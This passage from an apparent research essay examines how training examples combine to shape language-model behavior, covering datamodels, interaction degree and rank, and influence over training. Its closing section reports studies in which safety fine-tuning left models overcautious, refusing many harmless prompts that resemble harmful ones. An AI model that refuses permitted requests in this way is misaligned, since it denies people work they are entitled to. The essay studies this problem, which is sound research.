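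Log-odds are also hard to estimate for rare behaviors. If none of 1,000 sampled replies is deceptive, the estimate is minus infinity. Researchers can avoid this by using the probability the model assigns to a particular deceptive reply, but that doesn't measure how often the model deceives overall.

Gradient-based attribution methods usually need a substitute of this kind. *Concept Influence* (2026), for instance, requires a measure that is differentiable in the model's parameters, such as the loss on a set of sample answers. A count of replies that a judge labels deceptive is not differentiable. The documents with the largest effects on the loss may not have the largest effects on the count, especially when the sample answers cover only a few forms of deception.

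### From random halves to a nearly complete dataset

The additive share of the variance also depends on the sampling rate. Consider a behavior that needs all of *k* units. Its outcome is the product of the *z*_i, and each *z*_i equals *p* plus √(*p*(1 − *p*)) times its Fourier term. Multiplying these out gives every single-unit term a squared coefficient of *p*^(2*k*−1)(1 − *p*). There are *k* such terms, and the total variance is *p*^*k*(1 − *p*^*k*), so the degree-one share is

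*k* *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*).

The table gives the results for ten units.

| Sampling rate *p* | Training sets that show the behavior | Average influence of one unit | Share of variance at degree one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 5.6% | 0.08 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.39 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.91 | 96% |

The rule is the same in every row, but it goes from almost purely interactive to almost purely additive. At *p* = 0.99, a training set is usually missing at most one of the ten units, and a sum can describe those cases well. The sum fails only when two or more are missing. For example, it predicts that removing all ten lowers the outcome by about 9, but the outcome can fall by at most 1.

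If a behavior depended on a rule that needs ten units together, the best additive predictor would still have a correlation of about 0.98 in tests that remove 1 percent of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing this share, so near-perfect scores like its own could occur even if the behavior followed such a rule.

Results from random halves can mislead in the opposite direction. A unit with an average influence of 0.002 looks negligible, even though a model trained on the full dataset without that unit would not show the behavior.

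If any one of the ten units is enough to produce the behavior, the table applies with *p* replaced by 1 − *p*. The degree-one share is 59 percent when training sets contain a tenth of the pool and 1 percent when they contain half. When they contain nine tenths, each unit's average influence is one in a billion. Small training sets are therefore better for finding large redundant groups, and training sets that contain nearly the whole pool are better for finding small groups whose members are all necessary.

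Ilyas and colleagues saw the first part of this pattern in a simulation. They fitted linear regressions to 125 artificial examples with 150 features, each present in 10 to 50 percent of the examples. They then compared the actual effect of removing every example with a given feature to the datamodel's prediction. Datamodels from smaller subsets predicted this effect best for common features, which correspond to large groups, and datamodels from larger subsets did best for rare ones.

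A linear datamodel fit at one sampling rate can extrapolate badly to another, even when the outcome is smooth and shows little interaction at the first rate. When the ten refusal demonstrations are sampled at *p* = 0.5, a linear datamodel explains 98 percent of the variance in the refusal rate, but it predicts a refusal rate of 127 percent for the full set of ten. It also predicts that removing one demonstration from the full set lowers the refusal rate by 15 points, when the true drop is 2.

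Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary outcome could behave very differently at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, though they think a trained network probably changes little when its training set grows by 20 percent. That is plausible for overall accuracy, but a behavior with a threshold could change completely. If a behavior requires more than 550 of 1,000 documents, fewer than one in 1,000 training sets will produce it at *p* = 0.5, and more than 999 in 1,000 will at *p* = 0.6.

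A simple check is to train models at several sampling rates *p* and plot the average outcome. If the outcome is additive, the average is *c*₀ + *p*(*c*₁ + … + *c*_d), a straight line in *p*, so any curve is evidence of interaction. A straight line does not rule out interaction, because the curvature from complementary units can cancel the curvature from redundant ones. For example, a behavior that sums an AND pair and an OR pair has an average of *p*² + (2*p* − *p*²) = 2*p*.

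Experiments with real data confirm that influence changes with the size of the training set. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (Covert, Ji and colleagues, 2024) measured how much adding one example lowers a model's loss. For 1,000 movie reviews, the researchers estimated each review's average effect at ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000, using 1,000 random datasets per size. The effects shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*s*^α, where *s* is the dataset size and α is specific to the review. If the loss were additive, each review would have the same effect at every size. The formula explained 98.7 percent of the variation in average effects across reviews and sizes.

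α differs between examples, often falling between 1 and 1.5, so their ranking can change as the dataset grows. Suppose one example has α = 1.5 and helps twice as much as another with α = 1 in a dataset of 100. They help equally at 400 examples, and at 10,000 the second helps five times as much as the first. Covert and colleagues also found that the same example often helped in some datasets and hurt in others of the same size. They tested only small models, so the exponents may not carry over to language models.

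### Examples, documents and sources

The choice of training units determines which interactions an experiment can detect. Suppose a behavior needs two examples, so the outcome is *z*₁*z*₂, where each *z* is 1 if its example is included and 0 if not. If both examples are in the same document and the experiment removes only whole documents, *z*₁ and *z*₂ always equal the document's inclusion variable *u*. The outcome is then *u*², which equals *u* because *u* is 0 or 1, so the interaction disappears. Redundancy disappears in the same way, since *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁*z*₂ also becomes *u*. An XOR pair becomes *u* + *u* − 2*u* = 0, so the document seems to have no effect.

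Interactions between documents remain when an experiment removes larger units, such as whole websites, and can be easier to see. For example, two websites might each have 1,000 pages that teach the same behavior, with any one page enough to teach it. If an experiment removes random halves of the pages, every model will show the behavior and no page will have a measurable influence. If it removes whole websites instead, four kinds of training set (both sites, only the first, only the second, and neither) are enough to reveal an OR rule, in which the model shows the behavior if at least one site is present.

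Larger units also reduce the number of combinations to test, but they give only a net effect for each unit. A website with 500 pages that encourage deception and 500 that discourage it might have an influence near zero. A developer who saw only that score wouldn't know to remove the pages that encourage deception and keep the others.

At the other extreme, researchers can treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a unit. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, estimated influence between individual tokens in language models. Setting a token's weight in the training loss to zero leaves it in the text as context for later tokens. Deleting the token also changes that context, so the two kinds of removal can have different effects.

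Additivity is easier to achieve for large units of data than for small ones. A finding that 20 data sources have additive effects would help a developer choose among those sources, but it would be of very little help in predicting the effect of filtering examples within them.

### When the model sees the data

An inclusion vector records which units are in the training set but not when the model sees them. If each random seed shuffles the data differently, averaging over seeds also averages over orders. But developers often train in stages, with general web text first and carefully chosen conversations last, and large language models may see each document only once. Moving a document from an early stage to a late one can change the model without changing the inclusion vector.

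Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study leave-one-out influence at a particular training step, meaning how the final loss would change if one example were missing from that step and the data at every other step were unchanged. Two identical documents can have different influences under this definition, whereas standard influence functions give them the same score.

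Their estimate starts with the example's gradient at the step where the model trains on it, multiplied by the learning rate η. It then follows the resulting change in the parameters through the later steps, each of which multiplies the change by *I* − η*H*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *H* is the curvature of the loss on that step's data. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.01, each step removes 1 percent of the change. After 100 steps 37 percent is left, and after 500 steps less than 1 percent is left.

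How much of an example's influence remains therefore depends on the later data. Similar later examples have curvature in the same directions, so training on them gradually removes the change, while training on unrelated ones leaves it mostly intact. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document about quantum computing, which matters less if many similar documents follow. This is redundancy over the course of training, in which the earlier copies lose most of their influence.

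They applied the method to Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, trained on 1 percent of The Pile, a large text collection. Average influence was very high briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. To check whether this pattern was useful, they trained models on selected data during only some parts of training. Selecting data in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Selecting it only in the opening period, less than 4 percent of training, gave about half the benefit.

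The influence scores are less certain than the selection results. Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with exact retraining only for a small network on handwritten digits. They also used the formula for plain gradient descent in place of one for Adam, the more complex optimizer common in language-model training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies such mismatches as a source of error. It also found that, even with a formula matched to the optimizer, estimates were more accurate for steps near the end of training. The high scores at the start are therefore probably the least reliable.

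Examples interact within a single step as well. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how much closer a step brings the model's parameters θ to a reference point θ\*. If example *i* contributes Δ_i to the update and the whole batch contributes Δ, the example's score is

2Δ_i · (θ\* − θ) − Δ_i · Δ.

The second term depends on the rest of the batch, and it lowers the score if the other examples push in the same direction. The scores still add up exactly to the effect of the whole batch, because the formula divides each interaction equally between the two examples involved. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the underlying effects are additive.

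### How an effect can change sign

An example's effect can also reverse during training. Lee and colleagues showed this in a small network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Early in training, the dog example helps the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. When the network starts separating mammals from birds, the dog example worsens the network's predictions about the sparrow. This is probably because the network still represents the two animals almost identically, so an update that gives the dog mammal features gives them to the sparrow too.

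Retraining without the dog produced the same pattern. In another test, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, varying when the removal began, and measured the change in the loss on the cat. Removing the dog around pass 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. A single influence score for the dog would combine these opposite effects.

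Lee and colleagues explain the reversals with a theory of learning in phases. Their measure is based on the covariance between two examples' losses over the parameter settings that the model might plausibly have. A positive covariance means that giving more weight to one example helps with the other. During a transition, the model might be in either an old phase or a new one. If the new phase has probability π, the covariance is

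average covariance within the phases + π(1 − π) × (change in first loss) × (change in second loss),

where each change is the difference in an example's average loss between the phases.

Suppose the covariance within each phase is 0.2, and moving to the new phase lowers the first example's loss by 2 but raises the second's by 1. When π is 0.01 or 0.99, the total covariance is about 0.18, so the first example helps with the second. At π = 0.5 the total is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the first example hurts. Giving the first example more weight makes the new phase more likely, which raises the second example's loss. Other training data can also shift π, so the same example can help in one training set and hurt in another at the same point in training.

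Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia language models. Early in training, learning from opening brackets and similar marks helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. As the model learned to tell them apart, learning from one soon made it worse at predicting the other. Influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000. They estimated these effects from saved versions of the models, without retraining. To test the timing, they also trained a small language model. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the model began to learn to continue them sped up that learning much more than doing so earlier.

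If a document's effect reverses during training, this need not count as an interaction as long as the units record the stage of training. Suppose a document adds 1 to the outcome when the model sees it early and subtracts 1 when the model sees it late. If the document has one entry and the ordering is random, its average influence is zero. If "document seen early" and "document seen late" have separate entries, the outcome is additive, with contributions of 1 and −1. This works only if the reversal happens at a fixed point in training. If other documents can make it happen sooner, they can also change which of the two effects the document has.

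Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, makes the training set harder to define. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that removing an example changes both what the model learns from the data it already has and what data it will generate later. *RL-IF* (2026) therefore tracks an example's effects through later rounds of both training and data collection. A developer can still define an inclusion vector over the tasks, which are fixed in advance. A task's influence then includes the effect of every later attempt that would have been different without it.

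## When do high-order interactions appear, and can they be learned?

A linear datamodel for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 has 50,000 coefficients. Adding a coefficient for every pair of images requires about 1.25 billion more, and triples add another 21 trillion. Each trained network gives one outcome per test image, so the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained provide one observation for about every 4,000 pairs. At their speed of 17 seconds per network, training one network for each pair would take about 670 years.

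Researchers can estimate any one Fourier coefficient even when they have fewer runs than coefficients, because each coefficient is an average over training sets. With 300,000 runs, the squared error of each estimate is about 1/300,000 of the outcome's variance. But over 1.25 billion pairs, these errors add up to more than 4,000 times the variance, so a datamodel that used all the estimates would be useless.

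A search through all pairs of images could still detect a strong interaction. In random halves of the data, each of the four combinations of two images (both, neither, or either one alone) occurs in about 75,000 runs, so the standard error of their estimated interaction is about 0.007 standard deviations of the margin. Even if no pair interacted, the largest of the 1.25 billion estimates would be about six times that size by chance. The search could therefore identify only interactions larger than about 0.045 standard deviations.

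To learn interactions from a realistic number of runs, researchers have to assume that they follow some pattern.

### Assuming that few interactions matter

Most interactions may be close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used this assumption to study how words in a prompt combine to affect a language model's output. The work needed to check every interaction among up to *d* of *n* words grows like *n*^*d*. If only *s* interactions matter, the work needed for the *SPEX* search is roughly proportional to *s* × *d* × *n*.

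The search compares the outputs for specially designed subsets before and after switching some words in or out. Switching reverses the sign of a Fourier term if the term contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of reversals identifies which words belong to a large term. Because the method needs these subsets, it can't reuse the random halves of CIFAR-10.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, developed a version that works with random subsets, and applied it to the 300,000 existing CIFAR-10 networks:

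1. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the inclusion vectors and margins. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.
2. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which can be done exactly.
3. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves the fit, re-estimate them by regression.

The AND rule shows how the conversion works. Its tree first checks whether document A is present and predicts 0 if it isn't. If A is present, the tree predicts 1 when document B is also present and 0 otherwise, which is (1 + *x*_B)/2. A split on A equals the average of its two branches plus *x*_A times half their difference, so the whole tree is (1 + *x*_B)/4 + *x*_A(1 + *x*_B)/4. Expanding this gives the same four coefficients of 0.25 as before.

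Trees choose one split at a time, so they find an interaction most easily when some of its members also matter separately. This is true of AND and OR but not of XOR, where splitting on either document alone does not improve the predictions. Butler and colleagues found that large interactions among words or image patches in a model's input usually came with large effects for their subsets. When they simulated interactions without these subset effects, the trees did poorly. They did not check whether interactions among training data usually come with subset effects too.

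The CIFAR-10 analysis covered 60 test photographs, six from each class. The redundant sets consisted of training images that closely resembled one another. The complementary sets often combined images from different classes, the same pattern that Heo and colleagues derived for logistic regression.

The evidence is a collection of examples, and Butler and colleagues do not report how accurately their datamodel predicts the margins of new networks. For each photograph, they select the strongest fitted interaction of each kind, so they would find a pair even if all the fitted interactions were noise. The redundant pairs are unlikely to be noise, because the pictures in each pair closely resemble each other. The complementary sets are less convincing. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they found these with a heuristic, and in one case it selected redundant pictures of birds.

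They also had little data for a problem of this size. Their rule of thumb is that the number of subsets should grow in proportion to *n* log₂ *n*, which is about 780,000 for 50,000 images. They used 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* subsets in their tests on model inputs, but only 0.38 times for CIFAR-10. The examples make it plausible that particular images interact, but they do not show how much of the variance comes from interactions.

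### Assuming that similar training sets give similar outcomes

Zhang and colleagues make a different assumption, that two training sets with nearly the same units produce nearly the same outcome. Their kernel datamodel predicts the outcome for a new training set **z** by comparing it with each training set **z**_i that they have already observed:

prediction = Σ θ_i exp(−γ*D*_i),

where *D*_i is the number of units that are in one of the two sets but not the other. The constant γ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance, and the fit chooses the weights θ_i.

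This formula can represent any outcome, including highly interactive ones, but it gives more weight to low degrees. When *p* = 1/2, the similarity between two training sets is proportional to Σ ρ^|*S*| φ_S(**x**)φ_S(**x′**), with ρ = tanh(γ/2). The same powers of ρ appear in noise stability. For 50 units and the researchers' default γ of 1/50, ρ is about 0.01. The kernel in effect sets a prior with about 78 percent of the variance at degree one, 19 percent at degree two and 3 percent above that. It can therefore learn many weak pairwise interactions, but it needs much more data to learn a rule that requires ten units together.

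Zhang and colleagues also work out how a linear datamodel is related to influence functions. Let *g*_i be the derivative that an influence function estimates for unit *i*, and let *w*_ij be the second derivative of the outcome with respect to the weights of units *i* and *j*, both taken at the full training set. If third derivatives are small and there are enough training runs, the linear datamodel's coefficient is approximately

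θ_i ≈ *g*_i − (1 − *p*) Σ_j *w*_ij + ((1 − 2*p*)/2) *w*_ii.

The middle term is there because a random training set lacks a fraction 1 − *p* of the units. For the OR rule at *p* = 1/2, *g*_A is 0 and *w*_AB is −1, so the coefficient is 0.5. For the AND rule, *g*_A and *w*_AB are both 1, so the coefficient is again 0.5. If all the second derivatives are zero, the two methods agree.

Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regression on 455 examples from a small medical dataset and measured the true leave-one-out effect of each example on one test prediction. The coefficients of a linear datamodel had a correlation of 0.98 with these effects, and influence functions had a correlation of 0.97. An interaction term could hardly improve on that. But the model was very simple, and the datamodel's training sets each contained 430 of the 455 examples. Almost any smooth outcome looks additive when the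 training sets are so similar.

Interactions were more important when a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The researchers divided the training equations into 25 groups by the ranges of the two input numbers, and each training subset contained about 90 percent of the groups. To save computation, they fitted the datamodels to outcomes estimated from gradients, then compared the datamodels' predictions with the outcomes of models they had actually trained.

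The rank correlation for addition rose from 0.18 with a linear datamodel to 0.30 with the kernel. For the formula *a*² + *ab* + *b*², it rose from 0.44 to 0.52. These gains are uncertain because the kernel's score for addition had a standard deviation of 0.12 across five runs, and only ten of the 50 sampled subsets were left for testing.

The second formula also gave evidence about when additivity fails. With ordinary training, the curvature of the loss kept increasing, and the linear datamodel's correlation eventually fell to 0.01. The correlation stayed fairly steady when Zhang and colleagues used training methods that limit the curvature. The kernel datamodel continued to predict well in both cases, so the linear datamodel's failure was not just due to random noise. For this task, at least, the effects of the same data were closer to additive when training kept the loss flatter.

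### Degree and rank

A kernel gives every high-degree interaction a small expected size, but the tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues allow large ones, as long as a simple formula can describe them all.

If a behavior needs all of four documents, its outcome is *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄. Its interaction degree is four because the largest term in its expansion contains four units, but its rank is one because it is a single product. The rank of an outcome is the smallest number of products needed to write it as a sum, where each product has one factor per unit and each factor has the form α + β*z*_i.

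Low degree does not imply low rank, since the additive outcome *z*₁ + … + *z*₂₄ has degree one but rank 24. Nor does low rank imply low degree, since a product of all 24 variables has rank one. For 24 units, a formula with four products needs 192 numbers, whereas a polynomial with all interactions up to degree four needs 12,951.

A question that combines facts from different documents follows an AND rule, which is a single product no matter how many facts the question requires. The average over *m* such questions has a degree equal to the largest number of facts any one question requires, but its rank is at most *m*.

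Interchangeable sources produce an OR rule. If any of ten copies is enough, the outcome is

1 − (1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)…(1 − *z*₁₀).

This formula expands to 1,023 terms, with degrees up to ten, but its rank is only two because it consists of the constant 1 and one product.

Questions that need several facts, each with several sources, combine the two patterns. With three facts and two sources for each, the outcome is a product of three OR rules. It has degree six, and its rank is eight because each OR rule doubles the number of products.

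A tensor train is even more compact for such cases. It processes the units in a fixed order and summarizes those so far in a short list of numbers. Two numbers are always enough if the sources for each fact are next to each other in the order. They record whether every earlier fact has a source and whether the current one does. The list can become much longer if the sources are scattered, because it has to track several facts with sources still to come.

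### A task designed to produce interactions

Heidari and colleagues tested these datamodels on chains of addition modulo 31. For example, a small transformer might have to start at 2 and apply three relations, +4, +7 and +3, to reach 6, then 13, then 16. Each relation appears in the training data as a special symbol, whose meaning the model must learn.

The largest version had 24 optional groups of training data. Each chain needed three relations. One was always in the training data, and the other two appeared only in the optional groups, with three interchangeable groups for each. The researchers trained a new transformer on each of up to 1,024 random subsets, about 0.006 percent of those possible. The outcome was the log probability the model assigned to the correct final answer.

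The table shows the error on new random subsets as a fraction of the variance. The last column gives the typical error, in log-probability, when predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach a relation. All the datamodels, including the linear one, also adjusted for the number of groups in the subset.

| Datamodel | Error with 512 subsets | Error with 1,024 subsets | Error for removing a relation |
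|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairs (degree two) | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Triples (degree three) | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The linear datamodel failed to explain about two thirds of the variance, and more data hardly helped. This is close to what the task's design implies. If the model succeeded exactly when it had at least one source for each relation, 40 percent of the variance would be at degree one, 41 percent at degree two, 16 percent at degree three and 3 percent above that.

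By this calculation, a perfectly estimated datamodel with triples would have an error of 0.03, so the actual error of 0.342 comes mostly from having too little data. Fitting this datamodel means estimating 2,325 coefficients from at most 1,024 outcomes. The tensor datamodels did better mainly because they needed less data to learn low-degree interactions, and only slightly because they could represent interactions of degree four to six.

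The last column is a harder test because few random halves lack all three groups for a given relation. The datamodel with triples was much more accurate than the linear one on random subsets but less accurate on these removals. Even the tensor train's typical error of 1.40 means its estimate of the probability of the correct answer is off by a factor of four.

The tensor train also had an advantage that it would often lack in practice. One of its candidate orders placed groups teaching the same relation together, which required knowing how the researchers had built the task. The sum of products does not depend on the order, and it did nearly as well. A third kind of tensor datamodel, which arranges the units in a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear datamodel, so the type of low-rank formula matters a great deal.

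### Results on more ordinary tasks

The advantage was smaller in the Qwen2-7B experiment on sports and music. The training data covered five associations between a sport and a type of music, with one group of four documents for each side of each association. A single sum of products increased the variance explained from 58 to 67 percent, and averaging several increased it to 73 percent.

Some of the last gain may come from averaging several fits, which reduces estimation error, rather than from modeling interactions. The researchers did not average the linear datamodel in the same way. The datamodel with all pairs, which did no better than the linear one, had to estimate 56 coefficients from at most 88 different subsets. Still, in a separate analysis, both the tensor datamodel and one with pairwise terms placed four of the five matching sport and music groups, the pairs that should matter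 most, among the strongest interactions.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on every combination of eight groups from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They repeated this with three random seeds and six sizes of adapter, the small set of added parameters that fine-tuning changed. They tested how well each datamodel could recover the groups' average influences from a sample of the results.

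With 128 of the 256 possible subsets, the tensor train had a median error of 16.3 percent and the linear datamodel 17.0 percent. When the researchers combined the results for different numbers of subsets, polynomial and kernel datamodels did better than the tensor ones at all six adapter sizes. A simple datamodel can recover average influences more easily than it can predict outcomes, because a linear datamodel can have the correct coefficients even when its predictions are poor.

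A different experiment on AG News showed strong interactions. A simple word-counting classifier was trained on combinations of ten groups of articles, and with 512 subsets the linear datamodel had an error of 0.479. Polynomials reduced this to 0.044 and a sum of products to 0.014. The interactions probably arose because the researchers gave each group articles on a single topic. Each topic had only two or three groups, so about 57 percent of random subsets contained no articles on at least one topic. Groups on the same topic can partly replace one another, but the classifier does very badly when all of them are missing. Groups with mixed topics would probably have interacted much less.

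### Interactions during training

Interactions can also be much stronger in the middle of training than at the end. Heidari and colleagues took arithmetic expressions with two to five operators, split those of each length into two random halves, and trained models on all 256 combinations of the eight groups. They measured accuracy after every second pass through the data.

The share of the variance that no additive datamodel could explain peaked at about 66 percent and fell to about 22 percent by the end of training. The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the models learned to solve five-operator problems, but redundant by the end of training, with an average interaction of −0.20 in accuracy.

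The S-shaped curve relating log-odds to rates could explain this change, as it did for the refusal demonstrations, because accuracy starts near the bottom of the curve and ends near the top. An experiment that measures a behavior only in the final model would miss the earlier period when the two halves were complementary.

### Better predictions do not always mean better choices

Developers may want a datamodel with interactions mainly to help them choose training data. Suppose a model needs two facts to answer a question. Groups 1 and 2 each contain the first fact, and groups 3 and 4 each contain the second. All four groups have the same average influence, so an additive datamodel gives every pair of groups the same score. But only four of the six pairs let the model answer, and a datamodel with interactions can identify those four.

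In a 12-group version of the addition task, where each chain needed three relations from optional groups, the tensor train was much better than a polynomial with triples at finding complementary groups when given enough subsets. Heidari and colleagues used each model to rank all 220 sets of three groups by predicted three-way interaction, and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.04. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train scored 0.76 and the polynomial scored 0.32. With only 64, the polynomial was slightly ahead, at 0.20 to 0.17.

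This did not lead to better selections. When the researchers used the datamodels to recommend sets of four groups, all of the polynomial's sets covered every required relation, compared with 98 percent of the tensor train's.

In the 24-group task, they used each datamodel to choose the best set of three groups for each of ten chains, then trained models on those sets. With 512 subsets to learn from, the tensor train chose a set covering both relations for each of the ten chains. With 1,024 subsets, its prediction error was less than half as large, but it succeeded for only eight chains, the same number as the linear datamodel. The polynomial with triples succeeded for all ten with either number of subsets. These results come from a single random seed, so the difference between eight and ten could be chance.

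Still, accurate predictions might not help here, because the prediction errors were measured on training sets much larger than the ones the datamodels had to choose between. A random half of 24 groups contains about 12, and only about one in 7,000 contains three or fewer. Selecting the highest of 2,024 predictions also favors sets whose outcomes the datamodel overestimates, so a few large errors among very small training sets can lead to a poor choice while barely affecting the average error.

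## Do refusals come from a few examples or from many?

No published study seems to have fitted a datamodel with refusal as the outcome, estimated its residual, or retrained a model on many random subsets of its refusal data. Existing experiments either vary the number of refusals in the training set or remove one chosen group of examples. They give fairly good evidence about how many examples matter, but only indirect evidence about whether the examples' effects add or interact.

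The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could divide a few thousand refusal demonstrations into 20 or 30 groups and fine-tune a separate copy of a small model on each of several hundred random combinations of the groups. They could then measure the log-odds that a copy's reply begins with a word typical of refusals, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) does.

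Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) come closest to a fitted model of refusal in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Their regression uses 75 features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's internal activations to predict how likely the model is to begin a reply with "I can't". They also estimate how a training step on each of 200 examples would change the regression. But the regression's inputs are the model's features, not which training examples were included, so it can't show how training examples combine. It also classified only 64 to 70 percent of test prompts correctly.

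### Adding refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety demonstrations, most of them refusals. Replies became less harmful with only 100 demonstrations, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. With 2,000, the model was also overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

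Later experiments found that similar numbers of safety examples were effective in newer models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports repeating the experiment with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B responded safely to more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used only 256 safety demonstrations and 1,024 general examples. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 2 percent of the harmful requests in two standard tests, but about 21 percent in harder tests that included attempts to get around refusals.

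The number of examples at which the curve levels off depends on the model and the test. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, gave 2,000 more safety examples to models that already had safety training, which reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts by 10 to 30 percent.

In these results, a few hundred examples are often enough to teach a model to refuse. This doesn't show that a particular few hundred are responsible, because any 500 of 2,000 examples might be enough. Training on many random sets of 500 would test this. If refusal rates hardly varied between sets, the examples would be largely interchangeable.

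Redundancy could explain the leveling off, but so could an additive rule in which the effects add in log-odds. Suppose that without safety data, the log-odds of refusal are −2 for harmful requests and −7 for harmless requests that resemble them, and that every 500 demonstrations add 2 to both. With 1,000 demonstrations, the model refuses 88 percent of the harmful requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones. With 2,000, it refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and 73 percent of the harmless ones. The second thousand demonstrations change the log-odds as much as the first, but the effect is hard to see if we measure only refusals of harmful requests.

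Bianchi and colleagues' main curves can't be restated in log-odds because they show average harmfulness scores rather than refusal rates. Two newer studies allow the conversion, but only for refusal rates before and after training. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 refusals and 100 helpful replies, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. In the table, the refusal rates on harmless requests for Habibi and colleagues' model follow from the precision and recall they report.

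| Training data and test prompts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mixed examples, harmful prompts | 74% | 97% | 23 | 2.4 |
| 200 mixed examples, harmless prompts | 4% | 38% | 34 | 2.7 |
| Political refusals, political prompts | 9.5% | 84.8% | 75 | 4.0 |
| Political refusals, harmless look-alikes | 2% | 74% | 72 | 4.9 |

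In both studies, the log-odds of refusing harmless prompts rose at least as much as the log-odds of refusing the intended targets. This suggests that the training mostly raised a general tendency to refuse and did little to help the models tell the two kinds of request apart. The first two changes each have a standard error of about 0.6, because they come from 100 prompts of each kind and some of the rates are close to 0 or 1. Two points can't show whether log-odds rise linearly with the number of demonstrations, so the table doesn't establish additivity.

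### Refusals in different training sets

The wording of refusals in the training set can change how often a model refuses harmless requests, even when the number of refusals stays the same. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests with different replies. When each reply opened with a standard apology and then explained the refusal, the model fully answered 39 percent of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in one test. When they deleted the apology and kept the explanation, it answered 71 percent. With explanations that named the specific danger in each request, it answered 80 percent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6 percent or less on both standard tests. The trend was the same with larger safety datasets.

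How often a model refuses also depends on the other examples in the training set. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two sets of harmless examples, each combined with the same harmful requests and refusals. One was a general collection of about 22,000 examples. The other had only 248, chosen because they had features that might trigger a refusal and that also appeared in the harmful requests. The models trained with the smaller set refused far fewer harmless requests.

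A likely reason is that the matched examples stop the model from using superficial features as cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) argues that developers assemble training data in separate batches, and that models learn accidental correlations between a batch's features and its intended behavior. If every request containing a violent word is paired with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse because of the word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also argues that refusals spread because the model processes some prompts in similar ways, so training it to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the others.

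This suggests an interaction, because the effect of the refusals on harmless requests seems to depend on which harmless examples accompany them. But the same pattern could appear even if all the effects added in log-odds. If a model rarely refuses harmless requests before it sees any refusal data, the matched examples can barely lower its refusal rate, so their effect would appear only alongside refusals. A proper test would be to train on each harmless set with and without the refusals and compare all four outcomes in log-odds.

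### Removing the examples that matter

Removal experiments test more directly whether refusals depend on a small part of the data. In Rosser and Lee's filtering experiment, targeted removal usually did no better than random removal, but refusal was the main exception. The best selection methods were a language model that read each document and a probe, which is a simple classifier of internal activations. Even the smaller removal took out about 2,500 documents, so refusals could still depend on thousands of documents.

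Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviors but did not increase refusals. When Rosser and Lee added the top-scoring quarter of documents to the coding data, refusals returned. Together these results suggest that the model learned refusal from an identifiable minority of the fine-tuning data.

The same design could test for interaction. If effects add, adding a group of documents to the coding problems should raise refusals by as much as removing that group from the full dataset lowers them. But Rosser and Lee compared the model that received the top quarter with one trained without the top tenth, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one group.

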